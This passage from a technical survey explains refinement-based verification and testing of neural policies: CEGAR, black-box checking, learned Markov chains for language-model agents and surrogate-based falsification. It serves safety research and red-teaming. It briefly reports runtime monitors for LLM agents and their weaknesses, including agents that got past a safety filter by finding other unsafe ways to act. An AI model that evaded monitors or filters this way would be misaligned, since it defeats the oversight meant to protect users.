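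The reported practical limit is about 80 predicates, although two of the 8-puzzle proofs needed 123 and 128. The undecided runs had between 14 and 86 predicates when time ran out. Three of the four undecided policies with 64 neurons per layer had at most 26, so their rounds must have been very slow.

Witness splitting only roughly guesses where the network changes its decision, so a better guess might save rounds. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for the variables that matter to the decision. Their program moves some of the witness's values part of the way towards those of the reached state. If a solver proves that no such change affects the policy's choice, these variables get no predicates. They also tried placing the cut between the two states instead of at the witness.

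In tests of seven variants on 18 policies, with ten random seeds each, no variant was consistently best. Selecting variables produced fewer predicates per repair but more rounds, and the total number of predicates hardly changed. Cutting at the witness did somewhat better than cutting halfway. On nine policies, even choosing variables and cuts at random gave a running time within an order of magnitude of the best variant's. Running times also varied greatly between seeds, presumably because the solvers return different witnesses.

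### Policies that are safe because they stall

The policies in these tests could choose an impossible action, such as sliding a tile off the board. This ends the run, so the policy cannot go on to reach an unsafe state. In practice, developers often add a filter that restricts the policy to possible actions. In *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) checked the same policies with such a filter and found failures in both 8-puzzle policies that had counted as safe in 2023.

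The earlier proofs were correct for the system as defined, but they would mislead anyone who added the filter afterwards, because the two networks had avoided the unsafe positions only by getting stuck. A red team should therefore make sure the checked system handles impossible actions the same way the deployed one does.

The filter makes the solver's task harder. Without it, the policy picks "right" if "right" scores higher than every other action. With the filter, the solver has to consider two ways to rule out each other action: it has a lower score, or it is impossible. When this condition was encoded directly, the solver finished only on the smallest problems. Vinzent and Hoffmann rewrote the formulas and reduced the time for one four-block policy from 8,550 seconds to 17, compared with 5 seconds without the filter. The filtered version still left undecided four Blocksworld policies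 that the unfiltered version could settle.

### From possible failures to probable ones

A verifier that counts every possible outcome treats a policy that fails once in a million runs the same as one that fails every other time. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) therefore extends the method to probabilities. The user sets a bound, such as 0.2, and the program decides whether the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state can exceed it. The calculation assumes the worst starting state, and also the worst choice wherever the description of the environment leaves something open without giving probabilities.

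A counterexample may now need several failing paths, because one path rarely has a probability above 0.2 but several together may. In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) considered earlier proposals for the form of a counterexample, including sets of runs, trees, and Markov chains (models that move between states with fixed probabilities). They showed that none is general enough for all the properties they wanted to check. Vinzent and colleagues check a simpler property, so they can use a finite set of failing paths. Whenever the abstraction's failure probability exceeds the bound, some such set has a total probability above the bound.

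A set of paths can be spurious in four ways:

| | One path is spurious | The paths are spurious together |
|---|---|---|
| Because of the environment | The environment cannot make one of the moves. | Each path is possible, but no single starting state allows enough of them. |
| Because of the policy | The policy picks another action on the way. | The policy follows each path from some starting state, but does not follow all of them from the same one. |

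The right-hand column is new. Suppose the bound is 0.2 and the abstraction has three failing paths with probabilities 0.12, 0.09 and 0.06. The first two add up to 0.21, which exceeds the bound. But the 0.12 path may be possible only if the robot starts at (5, 8), and the 0.09 path only if it starts at (3, 4). The robot starts in one place, so these two paths contribute at most 0.12. Even if the third path were possible from (5, 8) too, the total would be 0.18, so the counterexample is spurious.

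The repair separates the two starting states. For each variable, the program adds a "less than or equal" predicate for every value that occurs in the two states except the largest. In the example, these predicates are x ≤ 3 and b ≤ 4.

The program goes through the possibilities in a fixed order and does the checks that involve the network last, because they take the most computation.

1. It finds the starting group and the open choices that give the abstraction its highest failure probability. If this is within the bound, the policy is safe and the loop ends.
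2. It collects the failing paths of this worst case, the most probable first, and tests each one on the environment alone. If the environment cannot follow a path, the program refines the abstraction and starts a new round.
3. Once the collected total exceeds the bound, a solver finds the starting state from which the possible paths have the largest total. If this total is within the bound, the program adds the probability of all paths it has not yet collected. If the sum is still within the bound, it separates the starting states, and otherwise it goes back for more paths.
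4. If the total from one starting state exceeds the bound, the program keeps only the paths that contribute to it and tests each of them on the policy. If the policy departs from one, the program applies witness splitting.
5. Finally, it asks whether the policy follows all the remaining paths from one common starting state. If so, the policy is unsafe. If not, the program separates the starting states.

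Without a cut-off, the second and third steps might never end, because a policy that can loop has infinitely many failing paths, most of them extremely unlikely. The program therefore stops collecting paths when their total probability is above the bound and the set contains a path with a probability below 0.00001. It then refines the abstraction, even though the counterexample may be real. This can add extra rounds, but it cannot lead the program to declare an unsafe policy safe, because it declares a policy safe only in the first step, which takes all paths into account.

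The fifth step is also stricter than necessary, because some of the remaining paths might exceed the bound by themselves even if the policy does not follow all of them from one state. When they do, the program treats a real failure as spurious in that round and has to find it again later.

The same calculations can give upper and lower limits on the policy's failure probability. The upper limit is the highest failure probability of the abstraction, and the lower limit is the total probability of a set of paths that has passed every check. A second version of the program starts with a bound of 0 and changes it in steps of 0.05, raising it after showing the policy to be unsafe and lowering it after showing the policy to be safe. It keeps all predicates from step to step and stops when the two limits are at most 0.05 apart.

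For a four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, searching for the limits took about two hours and gave a failure probability between 0.17 and 0.19. Checking only the bound 0.2 on the same policy took almost as long. On another policy, the program proved in 34 minutes that the failure probability is at most 0.5 while searching for the limits, but it ran out of time or memory when it checked only this bound.

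### What finished and what did not

Vinzent and colleagues tested the second version on 32 instances, each a policy with or without the filter for impossible actions. They had changed the problems so that chance events affect safety, such as blocks sometimes dropping onto the table in Blocksworld. Each run was again limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

| Outcome | Instances |
|---|---|
| Completed, failure probability at least 0.95 | 10 |
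| Completed, failure probability between 0.17 and 0.41 | 6 |
| Not completed, limits less than 0.3 apart | 5 |
| Not completed, limits 0.19 and 1 | 1 |
| Not completed, limits 0.1 and 1 | 10 |

The program thus completed half of the instances. On five of the others, it spent more than half its time analyzing counterexamples. The main cause was the number of paths collected, which exceeded 10,000 in six of the uncompleted runs. The cut-off did not help, because the sets became this large while their total was still below the bound.

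The ten instances with limits of 0.1 and 1 had a different problem. They include every Transport instance and all but two of the 8-puzzle instances. On these ten, the program spent at most 21 per cent of its time on counterexamples and collected only a few paths. Most of the time must have gone into building and searching the abstraction, as in the undecided runs of 2023. In Transport, the program spent almost all of its counterexample time testing single paths against the policy.

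Adding the filter raised the share of instances the program failed to complete from 7 of 19 to 9 of 13. Filtered policies tend to produce counterexamples made up of a great many unlikely paths.

Five established model checkers for probabilistic systems did far worse on the same instances. Four completed none, and the fifth, Storm, completed only one, taking 180 seconds where the new program took less than 80. However, these tools were not designed for neural networks, so Vinzent and colleagues first had to translate each network into ordinary automata.

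### Comparison with random testing

None of the 32 instances involved a rare failure. Even where the program made little progress, it showed a failure probability of at least 0.1 from the worst starting state. A few dozen rollouts from that state under the worst conditions would probably include a failure. The loop is useful here because it finds that state, but the experiments do not show how well it handles failures so rare that random testing would miss them.

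A newer set of problems allows a more direct comparison. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) applied the 2023 method to 26 neural policies, with 24 hours and 16 GB of memory for each. The problems include trucks on icy roads and a simplified logistics task from Airbus, and the largest have at least 10^44 states. The loop determined whether the policy was safe in only 5 of the 26 cases. Random rollouts found a failure in 18 of the other 21.

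The refinement loop contributed four proofs of safety, but rollouts were clearly better at finding failures on these problems, so a red team should try them first.

Putrich and colleagues also tried making the policy easier to verify. They trained new networks to imitate the original policies. Each hidden neuron in these networks is a logical formula that joins true-or-false statements about the state with "and" or "or". With the best network for each problem, the loop reached a verdict on 12 of the 26 problems when the networks were trained to copy the chosen action, and on 16 when they were trained to copy the scores. In one case the time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43. Most of the verdicts were "unsafe", though, and on some problems the networks that copied scores reached the goal far less often than the originals.

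All these methods except the rollouts need a complete description of the environment in integer variables and linear rules. The solver uses this description to decide every transition, and the weakest preconditions come directly from it. Planning problems come with such a description, but a robot in a real building or a language model operating a web browser does not.

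## Learning a finite model from the policy's behaviour

A tester who has no description of a system can still run it on chosen inputs and record the outputs. In 1999 Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed black-box checking, a refinement loop that needs only this access. A program uses the recorded runs to build an automaton, a model with finitely many states that moves between them as inputs arrive and can produce an output at each move. A model checker searches the automaton for failures, and the program replays each one on the real system.

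For a learned policy, the inputs are the observations it receives and the outputs are its actions. The tester can also treat the policy and its environment as a single system, whose inputs are whatever the tester controls, such as a user's instructions. The number of neurons doesn't matter because the learning program doesn't use the network's internals. The difficulty of learning the model depends on how many inputs there are and how much of the past affects the next action.

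Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, describe the loop in four steps.

1. Learn. The program sends sequences of inputs to the system and builds a model that agrees with all the outputs so far.
2. Search. A model checker looks for a sequence of inputs on which the model fails.
3. Replay. If there is one, the program sends it to the real system. If the system fails too, the failure is genuine and the loop ends. If not, the model was wrong about this sequence, and the program uses it to correct the model.
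4. Test the model. If the search finds no failure, the program runs more sequences on the real system and compares the outputs with the model's. Any difference goes back into learning. If there is none, the loop ends with the verdict that it found no evidence of failure.

CEGAR has no counterpart to the fourth step and does not need one, because its abstraction is an over-approximation. A learned automaton is only a surrogate and can miss failures, so the fourth step searches for them.

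### One round with a parcel robot

Suppose a learned policy controls a robot that carries parcels. The tester can offer the robot a parcel or tell it to unload. When offered a parcel, the robot takes it or leaves it. When told to unload, it always unloads everything. The safety property is that the robot never takes three parcels without unloading in between.

The best-known learning algorithm is Dana Angluin's L\*, which Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, explain in detail. It keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each way to continue. Each cell records the system's last output after that history and continuation. Histories with identical rows count as the same state, because no test so far distinguishes them. The first table for the robot is small:

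| History | Next: offer | Next: unload |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | takes | unloads |
| One offer | takes | unloads |
| One unload | takes | unloads |

All three rows are the same, so the first model has a single state in which the robot takes every parcel. The model checker returns three offers in a row as a candidate failure. On replay, the real robot takes two parcels and leaves the third, so the failure is spurious.

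The program now adds the histories "two offers" and "three offers" to the table. After two offers, the robot leaves the next parcel. "Nothing yet" and "one offer" still have identical rows, but adding one more offer to each gives histories with different rows, so they cannot be the same state. To separate them, the program adds a column for two further offers and records the robot's response to the second.

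| History | Next: offer | Next: unload | Next: two offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | takes | unloads | takes |
| One offer | takes | unloads | leaves |
| Two offers | leaves | unloads | leaves |
| Three offers | leaves | unloads | leaves |

There are now three different rows and so three states, which correspond to the robot carrying zero, one or two parcels. As in CEGAR, a spurious failure has split a state that was too coarse, but here the program grouped histories of inputs without any information about the robot's internal state.

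The model checker finds no failure in the new model, but the policy could still have a flaw that makes the robot take a third parcel on the seventh offer in a row. Filling the table required at most six offers in a row, so the model does not contain this failure, and only the fourth step can reveal it. If each input is equally likely to be an offer or an unload command, a random sequence of seven inputs has a 1 in 128 chance of being all offers, so a few hundred sequences would probably expose the flaw. If the robot took the third parcel only on the thirtieth offer, random testing would almost certainly miss it. No finite number of tests can rule out such a flaw unless the tester knows a limit on the number of states.

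### Searching unfinished models

In most applications, researchers learn the complete model and then run the model checker once. Pellen and colleagues measured how much work this takes. They used 77 models of real systems, including Bluetooth chips, programs for encrypted connections, and 30 controllers from the 2019 RERS competition, which are based on software from the chip-equipment maker ASML. Earlier researchers had already learned these models. Pellen and colleagues used them to simulate the systems, so they knew the correct answers.

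When the program could learn the full model, searching every intermediate model found violations with, on average, 3.4 per cent of the queries that full learning needed. It used 27.2 per cent as many queries to build the model and 1.9 per cent as many to test it. The comparison probably understates the advantage, because in most cases the experimenters stopped full learning as soon as the model matched the true one. An ordinary tester would not know that the model was correct and would keep testing.

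The RERS controllers were too large to learn completely within the limits set, but the method still found 94 per cent of their violations. One controller has 3,966 states, and models averaging 29 states were enough to find all five of its violations. This is the best evidence that a model can be useful for finding failures long before it is accurate. On another controller, though, the method found only three of eight violations.

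Pellen and colleagues also compared the method with a tester that derives its tests from the specification and learns no model. The comparison covered 27 violations in the simpler systems, with 50 repetitions each. Black-box checking found every violation in every repetition. The other tester could run ten times as many tests, but it never found eight of the violations, and it found only seven of the 27 in all 50 repetitions.

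These systems suit the method unusually well because each has a finite number of states and always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the tester chooses from a list of at most about 200 inputs. Someone has to write an adapter that translates each input into a real message, and the tests will never reveal a failure that depends on a detail the adapter leaves out.

The adapter matters even more for physical systems, whose inputs and outputs are usually real numbers. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) applied the loop to such systems and improved the fourth step. Simulating a self-driving car takes at least several seconds per run, so random testing is slow. Waga's program instead measures how close each run came to a violation and changes the inputs to get closer. If the speed limit is 120, for example, a run that reaches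 117 is more promising than one that reaches 80. With a genetic algorithm to change the inputs, the program found violations of more properties on average than with random tests. It also did better than Breach, an established tool that searches for violations without learning a model. The program can also reuse the learned model to check a different property.

### Recurrent networks

Pellen and colleagues did not evaluate their method on neural networks. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried essentially the same loop on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers forward as memory. Each network accepts or rejects the whole sequence. The specification is an automaton that accepts the permissible sequences, and a network fails if it accepts any other sequence.

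The program learns an automaton H with L\* and searches it for a sequence that H accepts but the specification rejects. If there is one, the program runs the network on it to see whether the failure is real. If there is none, it draws random sequences to check whether the network accepts anything that H rejects. This random check doesn't look for the reverse, because H only has to over-approximate the network. Random sequences can confirm the over-approximation only statistically.

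Before the loop can end with "property satisfied", the last check must find no difference in

(1/ε) × (ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) ln 2)

random sequences, where n is the number of earlier checks of this kind. The conclusion is then that the network wrongly accepts a random sequence with a probability below ε, and the method reaches this conclusion in error with a probability of at most γ. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both to 0.0005, which requires about 16,600 sequences in the first check. The guarantee applies only to sequences drawn in the same random way. It does not limit how often the network fails on sequences chosen by an attacker.

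The main experiment used 30 randomly generated automata with up to 30 states and five input symbols, and a network trained to imitate each one. The networks were tested against 138 specifications. Each specification permits everything the original automaton accepts, and usually more, so any violation was a mistake in what the network had learned. The experiment compared the loop with pure random sampling and with a method that extracts a complete automaton before searching it, allowing ten minutes per run.

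| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average number of queries | Average length of the failing sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 s | 286,063 | 111 |
| Extract first, then search | 30 | 444 s | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Learn and search together | 109 | 21 s | 28,318 | 11 |

Random sampling found the most violations, but the loop needed a tenth of the queries and returned much shorter sequences, which are easier for a person to understand. Extracting the automaton first was clearly worst. The extracted automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the loop, and a more complete model did not make up for the time it took to build.

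The automaton can also show that one failure belongs to a family. In one case the failing sequence was a, b, c, e, e, and the first four symbols formed a loop in the learned automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated those four symbols up to 100 times before the final e, and the network failed every time. They found such families for 81 of the 109 violations. This is useful in red-teaming because a developer who patches only the reported sequence would leave the other failures in place.

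The loop may never end on a recurrent network, because a network with real-valued memory can behave in ways that no finite automaton reproduces, such as accepting only sequences with equally many a's and b's. The program can then keep adding states forever. These networks are also classifiers with five possible inputs, so a policy that sees camera images or text would first need something like Pellen and colleagues' adapter to reduce its observations to a short list.

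### When the same inputs give different results

So far, a single replay has been enough to show whether a candidate failure is real. But many robots and most language-model agents behave partly at random, so the same inputs may lead to a failure on one run and not on the next. The property must then limit the probability of failure, and the model must include probabilities.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, built a complete abstraction refinement loop for this case. They start from logs of the system's variables and group the logged states by predicates, at first using only those in the property being checked. They then learn a Markov chain from the grouped logs.

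The program arranges the logged runs in a tree and merges points from which the runs continue in similar ways. In one example, 100 runs reach one point, and 10 of them enter the forbidden group at the next step. The other 90 reach a second point, and two of those enter the forbidden group at the step after that. If the two points are similar enough, the program merges them into one state with 12 moves into the forbidden group in 190 visits, a probability of about 6 per cent. Merging keeps the chain small but hides the difference between the first point's probability of 10 per cent and the second's of about 2 per cent.

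A model checker calculates the chain's failure probability. If it exceeds the limit, the counterexample is again a set of failing paths. Vinzent and colleagues could check such a set against the equations of the planning problem, but here there are none. Wang and colleagues run the real system repeatedly and count how many runs follow one of the paths. After each run, they update the ratio

(p₁/p₀)^d × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − d),

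where n is the number of runs and d is the number that followed one of the paths. The probabilities p₁ and p₀ lie slightly above and below the limit. If the limit is 0.2 and the margin 0.05, they are 0.25 and 0.15. Each run that follows a path then multiplies the ratio by about 1.67, and each run that does not multiplies it by about 0.88. With the error rates of 5 per cent used in the experiments, the counterexample counts as genuine when the ratio reaches 19 and as spurious when it falls to 1/19. In between, the system has to run again.

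After a spurious counterexample, the program compares each transition's probability in the chain with its frequency in the logs. It picks the transition whose probability exceeds its frequency by the most and tries to split the abstract state where that transition begins. It divides the logged states in that abstract state into those that were followed by the transition and those that were not. The program then uses a support vector machine, a standard classification method, to find a linear boundary between the two sets. If the boundary separates them well enough, it becomes the new predicate. Otherwise, the program tries the transition with the next largest gap, and it stops when it has tried them all.

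The main example is a protocol that hides the sender of a message by passing it among several users. The probability that eavesdroppers observe the true sender more than once must not exceed 0.2. The first chain has only two states, "at most once" and "more than once", and moves from the first to the second with a probability of 0.002 per step. Although this probability is small, the chain never stops, so it eventually reaches the second state with probability 1. The transition from the first state back to itself has the largest excess. To split that state, the program finds a predicate involving a variable that counts the protocol's runs. The new chain has a state in which the protocol has ended, and the chain's failure probability is below the limit.

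Wang and colleagues tested the loop on 13 configurations of four systems, including a simulated water treatment plant. They set each limit 20 per cent above the true failure probability, so "safe" was always the correct answer. The loop gave this answer every time, while two methods that learn a chain without refinement failed in about half the cases. For the water plant, the loop took 7 to 20 rounds, and the final chains had 274 to 974 states.

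The verdicts were more accurate than the probabilities they were based on. In one configuration the true failure probability was 0.27, but the final chain gave 0.15. In another it was 0.33, and the chain gave 0.23. With a limit of 0.2, the first chain would pass although the real system exceeds the limit. The loop would not detect this error, because it runs the statistical test only when the chain exceeds the limit and has no equivalent of the fourth step of black-box checking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and deliver the chain together with the verdict, which holds only if the chain is correct.

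### A model that includes the tester's choices

A Markov chain learned from logs describes the system's behaviour only under the inputs that were logged. A red team chooses its inputs, and a good attacker adapts them to the system's responses. Shijubo and colleagues therefore learn a Markov decision process, a model in which the tester chooses each input and chance determines the result.

The paper's learning algorithm extends L\* by storing output counts in the cells of the table. In one example, the first input leads to each of two outputs 15 times after one history and 5 times after another. The second input always leads to the same output after either history. The two histories do not differ under a statistical bound, so the algorithm treats them as one state. More runs may later show that they differ.

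The model checker now returns a strategy, a rule that chooses the next input based on what has happened so far. When the property describes a failure, the strategy is the best attack on the learned model. The program runs the strategy on the real system many times and tests whether failures occur as often as the model predicts. Since the tester cannot see the system's state, the program uses the outputs to track the current state in the learned model and chooses the next input from that state.

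If the two failure rates differ, the program searches the recorded runs for the shortest sequence after which the real frequencies differ from the model's, and relearns from there. If the rates match, it compares the system and the model on random inputs, as in the fourth step of black-box checking. This loop is more complete than that of Wang and colleagues because it also tests a model that looks safe.

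Shijubo and colleagues prove that the learned model becomes equivalent to the real system in the long run. The proof assumes that the system has a finite number of states and that its outputs reveal which of the possible next states it has entered. The benchmarks, which had at most 471 states and 12 inputs, included network protocols and robots on a grid, but no neural networks. The estimated probabilities were usually close to the true ones. Their method also tended to find better strategies than an earlier one, which mostly repeated the best attack found so far and often got stuck on it. The difference was clearest when the outputs revealed little about the system's state.

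### Markov chains for language-model agents

Researchers have recently learned Markov chains from the runs of language-model agents, but the two systems described here use only part of the loop. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the chain to warn of failures while an agent is working. Experts choose the predicates for each domain. For a household robot, these might record whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The experts also list transitions that cannot happen, such as a vehicle reaching its destination after a crash.

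The program estimates the probability of each transition by counting how often it occurs in the logs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 cases, so this transition has a probability of 17 per cent. The program can add one to the count of every permitted transition so that those missing from the logs are not treated as impossible. This has a large effect on rare states. If a state has occurred three times and has four permitted transitions, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/7.

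During a run, the program identifies the agent's current state, and a model checker calculates the probability that the agent will remain safe from there. If this probability falls below a threshold such as 0.9, the program adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the agent. In household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent still completed 80 per cent as many tasks as before. The strictest version, which stops the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but lowered task completion further.

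Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. They learned each chain from 30 runs, which they note is far too few for the method's formal guarantee. Their program still warned before every violation in seven scenarios. The average warning time ranged from a hundredth of a second to 39 seconds, depending on the scenario and the threshold.

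ProbGuard performs the first two steps of the refinement loop, building an abstraction and calculating the probability of failure in it. It does not replay candidate failures to check whether they are real. The predicates and the chain's probabilities are fixed before deployment, so a false alarm changes neither.

This is a particular weakness for a monitor that intervenes, because the chain describes an agent acting without interruption. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which a filter blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. A chain learned without the filter might contain few of those alternatives. Dantas and colleagues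 consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on such agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. They also give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

Choosing predicates by hand is difficult when an agent's actions are free text. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do the grouping instead. The language model reads all the runs, proposes categories for the agent's actions and the environment's responses, merges categories that mean the same thing, and assigns each step of each run to a pair of categories. A learning program of the same type as the one in Wang, Sun and colleagues' loop then turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain.

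One study applied this method to an agent that looks for security weaknesses in computers set up for such tests. The agent had 20 runs on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 turns per run. For one machine, the chain showed that the agent often kept exploring after it had the information it needed. It went straight to the goal in only 30 per cent of cases.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues then used the chains to guide two smaller language models through the same tasks. In 60 attempts without guidance, the larger model succeeded once and the smaller three times. When a program followed the chain during the run and suggested one step at a time, the larger succeeded 23 times and the smaller 17. The chains evidently contain useful information about what works on these machines. But the experiment does not test whether the chains give the right probability for rare or harmful behaviour, which a red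 team would need to know.

There is reason to doubt that they could. One of the chains has 57 states but was built from 20 runs with at most 400 steps in total, or about seven per state. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in any of the 20. The same model drove the agent and labelled the steps, so the labels may omit distinctions that the agent also missed when it acted.

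ATLAS performs only the first step of the loop. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave model checking of the chains to future work. The method has no replay step and cannot split a category after a false alarm, although new runs are easy to label and can be added to the data. Lopez-Miguel et al. also mention TriCEGAR, published by other researchers in January 2026, which uses decision trees to derive predicates from an agent's logs.

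Replaying a candidate would be the easier step to add, because the statistical test of Wang, Sun and colleagues requires only more runs of the agent. Their way of splitting a state would be harder to transfer, because it draws a boundary through numerical variables and a category such as "found something useful" has no numerical boundary. A language model could propose a finer category, but someone would have to check that it separates the runs that fail from those that do not.

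## Replacing a slow simulator with a fast approximation

Replaying a candidate failure requires only one more run of the system, but a single run can take hours. A computer model at the satellite company LuxSpace takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day in orbit. A search for failures often tries hundreds or thousands of inputs, and a thousand runs of this model would take about two months.

*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) adapts CEGAR to slow models, using it to find failures instead of proving safety. Its program, ARIsTEO, runs the slow model once on a random input and fits an equation, called the surrogate, to the recording. It then tries a hundred or more inputs on the surrogate, searching for one that violates the requirement, and runs the slow model on the input it finds. If the slow model meets the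 requirement on that input, ARIsTEO adds the new recording to its data, refits the surrogate and searches again.

One run is enough for a first fit because it yields about 2.8 million data points. The inputs are the temperatures of four satellite components, and the output is the direction in which the satellite points. In the simplest type of equation, with one input u and one output y, the next output is a weighted sum of recent values plus noise:

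y(t) = a₁y(t − 1) + … + aₙy(t − n) + b₁u(t − 1) + … + bₘu(t − m) + e(t).

Fitting means choosing the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the surrogate's outputs and the slow model's. A refinement in CEGAR removes the false alarm, but refitting may not. Because the new weights minimize the average error over all the data, the refitted surrogate may still predict a violation for the input just found to be harmless. The form of the equation also stays the same, so the surrogate does not become more detailed from round to round.

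### Distance from a violation

Like Waga's program for black-box checking, the search scores each run by how close it came to a violation. The satellite's pointing error is the angle between its actual and its intended orientation, and the requirement is that this error stay below 2 degrees for 24 hours. The score of a run is

min over t from 0 to 24 h of (2 − error(t)).

The score is 0.6 if the error peaks at 1.4 degrees and −0.3 if it peaks at 2.3 degrees. A negative score means a violation. The search changes the inputs to lower the score. Each temperature curve passes through 16 adjustable points, so the search has 64 numbers to vary.

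### Comparison with direct search

Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-Taliro, an established tool that searches the slow model directly and that ARIsTEO uses to search its surrogate. Repeating the comparison enough times on the satellite model would have taken about 50 years, so they used five public models that run quickly and limited the number of runs as if each were slow. They estimated from the satellite timings that S-Taliro could complete about 1.2 simulations in the time ARIsTEO needs for one round, so they gave ARIsTEO between 5 and 15 rounds and S-Taliro between 7 and 19 simulations.

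| Model | Runs with a violation found, ARIsTEO | Runs with a violation found, S-Taliro |
|---|---|---|
| Car with automatic transmission | 95% | 8% |
| Automotive model from Toyota | 100% | 85% |
| Health-care model | 31% | 12% |
| Smart home, first version | 6% | 6% |
| Smart home, second version | 7% | 8% |
| Average | 48% | 24% |

The paper describes this as 23.9% more violations, but the figure is in percentage points, so ARIsTEO found about twice as many. Nearly three quarters of the difference comes from the transmission model. The paper also reports that ARIsTEO took 31.3% less time, an estimate based on the satellite timings. The rounded averages of 19 and 25 hours give a reduction of only about 24%.

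On the satellite itself, ARIsTEO searched for violations of the 2-degree requirement and two stricter versions, each with a wide and a narrow range of temperatures. It found a violation in each of the six cases, taking about four hours per case. S-Taliro, which ran only on the stricter versions, found none in four hours, but that was enough time for only two or three simulations.

The search found all its satellite violations in the first round, before any refitting, so the study supports searching a surrogate but provides no evidence about refinement. The results on the public models are also inconclusive, because Menghi and colleagues did not test a version that never refits. The success rate on the transmission model rose from 85% with five rounds to 100% with thirteen, but on the health-care model it fell from 33% with five rounds to 13% with fifteen.

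### Real failures that the surrogate hides

The fitted equation is not an over-approximation, so the search can miss a real failure, for example when the equation predicts a peak error of 1.8 degrees for an input that really produces 2.1. The fourth step of black-box checking could expose this mistake, but ARIsTEO has no equivalent step. A search that finds no failure therefore doesn't prove that the satellite has none.

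Later tools use the same loop with different surrogates. FReaK approximates a nonlinear system with a linear model in a larger set of variables. Because the model is linear, a solver can calculate the run with the lowest score instead of trying one input after another. If that run proves spurious, FReaK simulates more runs and retrains the model, as *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains.

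*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) lists results from a 2025 competition that allowed up to 1,500 simulations per run. FReaK performed best on 20 of the 21 requirements, and ARIsTEO performed best on the other. Four of the requirements concern neural-network controllers. FReaK found violations of all four in every run, using an average of 2 to 192 simulations depending on the requirement, whereas random inputs violated only one. The higher averages suggest that FReaK retrained its surrogate many times, so these results are better evidence for refinement than the satellite study.

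A language model can also reduce the number of simulations needed, without a surrogate. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had one propose each test after reading the requirement, the names of the inputs and the results so far. The model can use names such as "throttle" and "speed" to guess what to try. This method came first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements, and on six of them its first simulation always produced a violation. However, on three of the four requirements for neural controllers, it found a violation in at most one of ten runs, each limited to 100 simulations.

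### Predicting where a trained agent fails

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, which also produces data for a surrogate. The agent goes through thousands of episodes in varied situations and fails in some of them. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a small neural network on a log of these episodes. For a parking agent, the network receives the target space, the car's position and heading, and the spaces already taken. It estimates the probability that the agent will fail, without modelling what happens during the episode.

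Their tool, Indago, usually starts from a situation in which the agent failed during training. It changes the values that most affect the estimate, keeps the changes that raise it, and then runs the real agent in the most promising situation. It can improve one situation at a time (hill climbing) or use a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate many. Biagiola and Tonella tested it on agents that park a car, control a walking humanoid robot, and drive along a track using camera images. The table shows the average number of failures in 100 proposed situations.

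| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest estimate among many random situations | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago with hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago with a genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but they were more alike, so Biagiola and Tonella prefer hill climbing. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago by making variety a second goal of the search. The simpler method of replaying situations from the training log produced 31 failures in parking, more than either version of Indago. After further training, the agents could handle all the situations in which they had failed, so none was impossible.

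On held-out episodes from the log, the networks flagged only 17% of the failures in parking, 48% for the humanoid and 12% in driving. Biagiola and Tonella accepted this low rate to reduce false alarms, but most of the situations flagged in parking and driving were still harmless. Indago never retrains its network after a false alarm, so it performs every step of the loop except refinement.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found further problems with testing from a training log, which records failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. When tested on situations from a parking log, the finished agent avoided more than half of the recorded failures. A search that starts from old failures also tends to return to them. In driving, a genetic search with a single network of Indago's type found an average of only 0.4 new failures in 50 proposals. High failure counts such as the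 42 in the table may therefore include many repeats.

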